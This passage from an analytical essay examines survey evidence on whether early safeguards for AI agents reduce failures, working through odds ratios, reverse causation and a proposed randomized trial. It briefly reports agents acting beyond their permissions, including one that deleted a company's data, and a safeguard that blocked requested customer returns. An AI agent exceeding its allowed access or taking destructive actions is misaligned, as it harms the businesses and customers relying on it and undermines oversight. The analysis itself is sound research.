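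EY also found that companies with real-time monitoring were 34% more likely to report improved revenue growth and 65% more likely to report improved cost savings. Overall, 54% reported improved revenue growth, so if half the companies had monitoring, the figure would be about 62% for those with it and 46% for those without. But these are gains from using AI, and EY's release doesn't link monitoring or oversight committees to smaller losses. Only about ten of the 975 reported no loss, too few to learn what they did differently.

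The companies had already adopted an average of seven of EY's ten measures for responsible AI, so the losses were not limited to firms that had done nothing. The dollar figures also deserve some caution, because when EY asked the executives to match controls to five AI risks, only 12% on average answered correctly.

BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine countries or regions. According to BSI's *Human by Design* (2026), a companion study, *The cost of AI failure*, found that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the past year and 38% had an AI governance programme. Mills (2026), in *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias*, dates that study to October and adds that 47% had a formal process for managing AI incidents.

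It is easy to read the first two figures as cause and effect. But suppose both describe the same 100 organisations. The totals fit either of these extremes, and anything in between:

| | Failures among the 38 with a programme | Failures among the 62 without one |
|---|---|---|
| Programmes look as good as possible | 13 (34%) | 62 (100%) |
| Programmes look as bad as possible | 38 (100%) | 37 (60%) |

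EMA surveyed organisations about abilities closer to audit and recovery. According to TechInformed, the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. An agent had acted outside its intended scope at 65% of these organisations: 29% of respondents reported a measurable impact and 36% a near miss. Cequence Security, which sells protection for agents, sponsored the survey.

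Only 32.2% could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Just over 46% couldn't easily produce a complete audit trail of one agent's past 30 days. To test the claim, EMA would have to compare losses at organisations with and without these abilities. It would have to treat near misses carefully, since some probably show safeguards working as intended.

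The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, reports that 47% of organisations had a security incident involving an agent and that 53% said agents sometimes or occasionally exceeded their permissions. Neither figure matches EMA's, probably because the surveys used different questions and samples.

The survey of 3,600 decision-makers, run by the research firm Vanson Bourne at companies with revenue above $500 million, provides the closest evidence on the timing of safeguards. Among companies that had deployed or scaled AI at speed, Pogorelec reports, 46% had security, privacy or compliance problems and 25% had lost visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. There is no figure for slower companies, so these results don't show whether speed made a difference. Fast deployment also doesn't necessarily mean late safeguards, since a fast company may have built good ones quickly.

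### The base-rate problem

For the 2026 edition of its annual breach study, IBM (2026) analysed Ponemon Institute research on 602 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2025 and February 2026. About one in five reported an attack on an AI model or application, and 92% of those lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The previous year's share was 97% (IBM, 2025).

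The 92% is evidence that missing controls lead to breaches only if a smaller share of companies without a breach lack the same controls. If nearly every company lacks them, nearly every company with a breach will lack them too, whatever caused the breach.

Researchers can make this comparison with an odds ratio. Suppose they study 100 companies that had an AI breach and 100 that did not. In the breach group, 92 lacked controls and 8 had them, so the odds of lacking controls were 92/8, or 11.5. In the other group, 60 lacked controls and 40 had them, so the odds were 60/40, or 1.5. The odds ratio is 11.5/1.5, or about 7.7.

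odds ratio = (92/8) ÷ (60/40) = 11.5 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 7.7

When breaches are rare, this means that a company without controls is roughly 7.7 times as likely to have one. The ratio falls quickly as the missing controls become more common:

| Companies without a breach that lack controls | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 80% | 2.9 |
| 90% | 1.3 |
| 92% | 1.0 |
| 95% | 0.6 |

In the bottom row, companies with a breach are more likely than the others to have had controls. Rates this high do occur for vaguer shortcomings, such as the governance gaps reported in EconoTimes' *HFS Survey Finds 96% of Respondents Report Significant AI Governance Gaps* (2026), which describes a study by HFS Research with the cloud company Rackspace. If 96% of companies have gaps, almost any group of failed projects will have them too.

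Every organisation in IBM's 2025 study had suffered some kind of breach, so the study can't provide the missing share or establish that ungoverned systems are more likely to be breached.

The 602 organisations also allow a rougher comparison. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed reading of the 2026 report, notes that 40% of them, or about 241, applied access controls to AI models and data. About 126 organisations had an AI breach, and only some 10 of those had proper controls. So about 231 of the remaining 476 had controls and 245 didn't. The odds of an AI breach were therefore about 11 times as high without controls as with them, from (116/10) ÷ (245/231).

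This is strong evidence only if the two questions were the same, and they may not have been. The 92% refers to "proper" controls, and a company whose AI system has just been breached has reason to call its controls improper. If 40% of the companies with an AI breach had some access controls, the same share as in the whole sample, the odds ratio would be exactly 1. To fit IBM's figures, four in five of the breached companies with controls would have to have judged them inadequate, which is a high share but possible after a breach.

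Ponemon's methods raise further doubts. According to Emerging Europe, Ponemon selected organisations by judgement, relied on self-reported data, and considered its sample biased towards organisations with mature security programmes.

### Why the surveys don't settle cause

Even a survey that published the right comparison would face three problems.

In IBM's study, breaches cost an average of $4 million at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in their security work, compared with $5.93 million at those that used none. IBM didn't adjust for the maturity of each organisation's security programme. A company that buys these tools probably also trains its staff and tests its backups, and any of that could explain the difference.

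The bias can also make safeguards look less effective than they are. BSI reported in July that 34% of large enterprises and 16% of smaller ones had governance programmes, and that the companies using AI most widely were likely to have the most established programmes. A retailer with 50 agents may have better safeguards than one with a single agent and still suffer more failures, because it has far more agents that could fail.

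Companies also add controls after something goes wrong. In another survey for IBM, of 3,221 executives in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, 80% said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leaders in the past year. Of those, 40% had changed their AI governance in response (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*). In the breach study, 64% of organisations planned to spend more on security after their breach.

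This can reverse the apparent effect of a safeguard. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies start the year with safeguards, which halve the risk of a serious failure from 40% to 20%. During the year 40 of these companies have a failure, as do 320 of the other 800. If 40% of those 320 then add safeguards, a survey in December would find:

| | Companies | Had a failure that year |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in December | 328 | 168 (51%) |
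| No safeguards in December | 672 | 192 (29%) |

The safeguards halved the risk, yet the survey would make them look harmful. Asking when each company introduced its safeguards would remove the problem.

Finally, companies that keep better records find more failures. If one retailer makes 40 double refunds a year and notices 90% of them, while another makes 80 and notices 40%, the careful retailer would report 36 and the careless one 32. In EMA's survey, seven respondents said they most often first heard of an agent's out-of-scope behaviour from a customer or partner. These companies surely miss some incidents that no customer mentions.

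Changes over time are no more conclusive. Between IBM's two studies, the share of organisations with an AI-related security incident rose from 13% to 21%, while five of the six governance controls that IBM measured in both years became less common. The sixth, adversarial testing, rose from 22% to 25%. But each study used a different sample, and wider use of AI could have increased incidents by itself.

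### Workplace inspections in California

The nearest good causal evidence comes from factories and other workplaces in California, where the safety regulator randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

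Inspections reduced the injury rate by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%. Together, these estimates imply that the average cost per injury fell by about 18%. The researchers found no evidence that inspected companies lost jobs or sales or were less likely to survive.

Random selection deals with two of the problems in the AI surveys. Well-run companies were no more likely than others to be inspected, and an injury couldn't prompt an inspection. The injury figures came from workers' compensation claims, so they didn't depend on what inspectors found.

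The percentages won't apply to AI agents. California's inspectors could order changes and impose fines, whereas most agent safeguards are voluntary. The inspectors also knew what to look for, such as an unguarded blade, while experts still disagree about which safeguards work for agents. And the study measured mostly ordinary injuries, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

The workplaces were already operating when the inspectors arrived, so the study shows that outside scrutiny can reduce harm even when it comes late. It can't show whether the same scrutiny before opening would have reduced it more.

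### Evidence on agents and on timing

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned companies to build agent safeguards early or late. Existing controlled experiments test single mechanisms. Sah and colleagues, for example, eliminated duplicate payments in simulated systems by adding idempotency keys. This is good evidence that the keys prevent duplicate payments, but it doesn't provide an estimate of a company's losses over a year.

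Anthropic made auto mode the default later on its Enterprise plan than on its other plans, so researchers could compare how the rate of serious harm changed on each plan during the gap. This would avoid some of the bias in Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, where users had chosen their own mode, though Enterprise customers differ from others and anyone could change the setting. However, it would compare two kinds of approval, so it would not show how early safeguards compare with late ones.

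Insurers are well placed to study this question because they ask about controls before a loss occurs. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to cyber-insurance questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that automatically applied secure settings to their systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident, though part of the gap may exist because those companies were better run in general. The data also don't cover agents, for which there seems to be no comparable public dataset of insurance claims.

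There is even less evidence on timing itself. Software engineers have long believed that problems become much harder to fix the longer they are left, and the case for early safeguards often relies on the same intuition. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2017) tested this belief in *Are delayed issues harder to resolve?* with data from 171 software projects and found no consistent evidence for it. All the projects followed a disciplined development method, which may have caught the worst problems early. The belief may still hold for less disciplined projects, but deployers shouldn't take it for granted.

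Some safeguards have to exist before the failure. A company can't go back and log what an agent did last month, and PocketOS couldn't make a recent backup after its agent had deleted the data. This is a good argument for having logs and backups before an agent can do serious damage, but a weaker one for finishing every safeguard before launch.

Suppose recovery for the refund agent takes 90 days to build, whether before or after launch. On the earlier figures, the retailer loses $1.00 per refund without recovery. At 1,000 refunds a day, launching immediately would lose $90,000 before recovery was ready, so the retailer should build recovery first.

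Suppose the agent gets only 0.2% of refunds wrong instead of 0.5%. Each refund is then worth $2 − 0.002 × $600, or +$0.80, even without recovery. An immediate launch would earn $72,000 during the 90 days. Waiting would make sense only if it saved more than that, either because retrofitting is more expensive or because the agent might cause a rare, very large loss in the meantime.

Waiting to deploy agents would still produce fewer failures in total, but only because an agent that isn't running can't fail. A fair comparison has to use the number of failures per action.

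### Costs and side effects

Safeguards take money and staff time. Slater-Robins (2026), in *The hidden cost of AI is now governance*, describes a growing burden of approvals, audits and human oversight. Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* reports that 38% of 951 respondents said their main approach to agents required human approval, and only 7% of companies ran fully autonomous agents in production. Bain agrees with overseeing consequential decisions, but warns that many companies based their investment on the savings from full automation.

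Safeguards can also stop useful work, as POLAR did when it blocked returns that customers had asked for. Slow approval may also drive people to unsupervised tools. Pogorelec quotes a manager at a Canadian healthcare company who uploads company information to an AI app despite understanding the risk, and who thinks that "blocking access doesn't work". In IBM's 2026 study, 43% of organisations reported security incidents involving AI tools they hadn't approved. Breaches involving such tools cost $5.39 million on average, compared with $4.99 million for all breaches. These figures don't measure how many employees turned to unapproved tools because the official process was slow, but a company that adds safeguards should check whether work moves to them.

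Safeguards can also lead people to take more risk because they feel protected, an effect called risk compensation. The economist Sam Peltzman popularized the idea in 1975 by arguing that drivers of safer cars drove less carefully, which offset the lives that car safety rules saved. Later research has often found a smaller effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, found that seat belts saved lives, with no significant evidence that drivers compensated. Risk compensation is therefore worth measuring, but it doesn't justify assuming that safeguards are useless.

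A deployer has more room to compensate than a driver does, because greater autonomy is often the reason for building the safeguard. Suppose the retailer adds recovery and then raises the agent's workload from 1,000 refunds a day to 4,000:

| | 1,000 refunds, no recovery | 4,000 refunds, with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per day | 5 | 20 |
| Uncorrected errors per day | 5 | 5.6 |
| Cost of errors per day | $3,000 | $3,648 |
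| Net value per day | −$1,000 | about +$4,350 |

Recovery has made each refund safer and the agent profitable, but the total cost of errors has risen. That may be worthwhile for the retailer, but it is less so for customers if the agent also sends four times as many emails, because customers bear much of the harm when an email discloses an address.

Believing that a safeguard is in place can encourage the same expansion even when the safeguard is missing. In EMA's survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited agents to the access their tasks required. A company that expands what its agents are allowed to do because of that confidence takes on more risk without the protection it believes it has.

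### A study that could test the claim

A vendor that supplies agents to thousands of businesses could run a randomized trial to test whether early safeguards reduce costly failures. Every customer would get basic protections from the first day, such as spending limits and backups, because it would be wrong to leave anyone exposed to severe harm for an experiment. The vendor would then randomly assign new customers to receive a fuller package either at launch or six months later. The package might contain a complete audit trail, tools that rerun failed cases to find the cause, and a tested way to undo actions.

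The trial would give two separate results:

- In the first six months, only the early group has the package. A difference in losses would show whether the package works.
- In the next six months, both groups have it. If the late group still has more or costlier failures per action, building early has a lasting advantage.

The vendor would also record what each customer spent to install the package, which would test the belief that retrofitting is more expensive. The analysis should keep customers in their assigned group even if they switch the package off. Otherwise the most careful customers would again be concentrated in one group.

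Outcomes have to be measured the same way in both groups. Outside reviewers who don't know which group a customer is in could randomly sample actions from payment statements and other records that don't depend on the agent's own log. They would count uncorrected losses per 1,000 actions and total losses. They would also record refused tasks, staff hours and any increase in what customers let their agents do alone. If losses per action fell while total losses rose, that would suggest risk compensation.

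The trial would need to be large. Suppose 30% of customers in the late group have a costly failure during the first six months. The vendor would need about 290 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 20%. Detecting a relative reduction of 9.4%, the size of the fall in California's injury rate, would take about 4,000 in each. If the trial measured losses in dollars, it might need even more customers, because a few very large losses can dominate the average.

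Testing the safeguards as a single package also wouldn't show whether the log, the explanations or the undo function caused any reduction in failures. The vendor could add a group that received only the undo function, but this would require a larger sample. The vendor should register its plan in advance and let independent researchers publish the results, because it has an interest in showing that its product works.

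The trial would still be too small to measure the package's effect on rare disasters. If one customer in 1,000 suffered a ruinous loss and the package halved that risk, the vendor would need about 47,000 customers in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.
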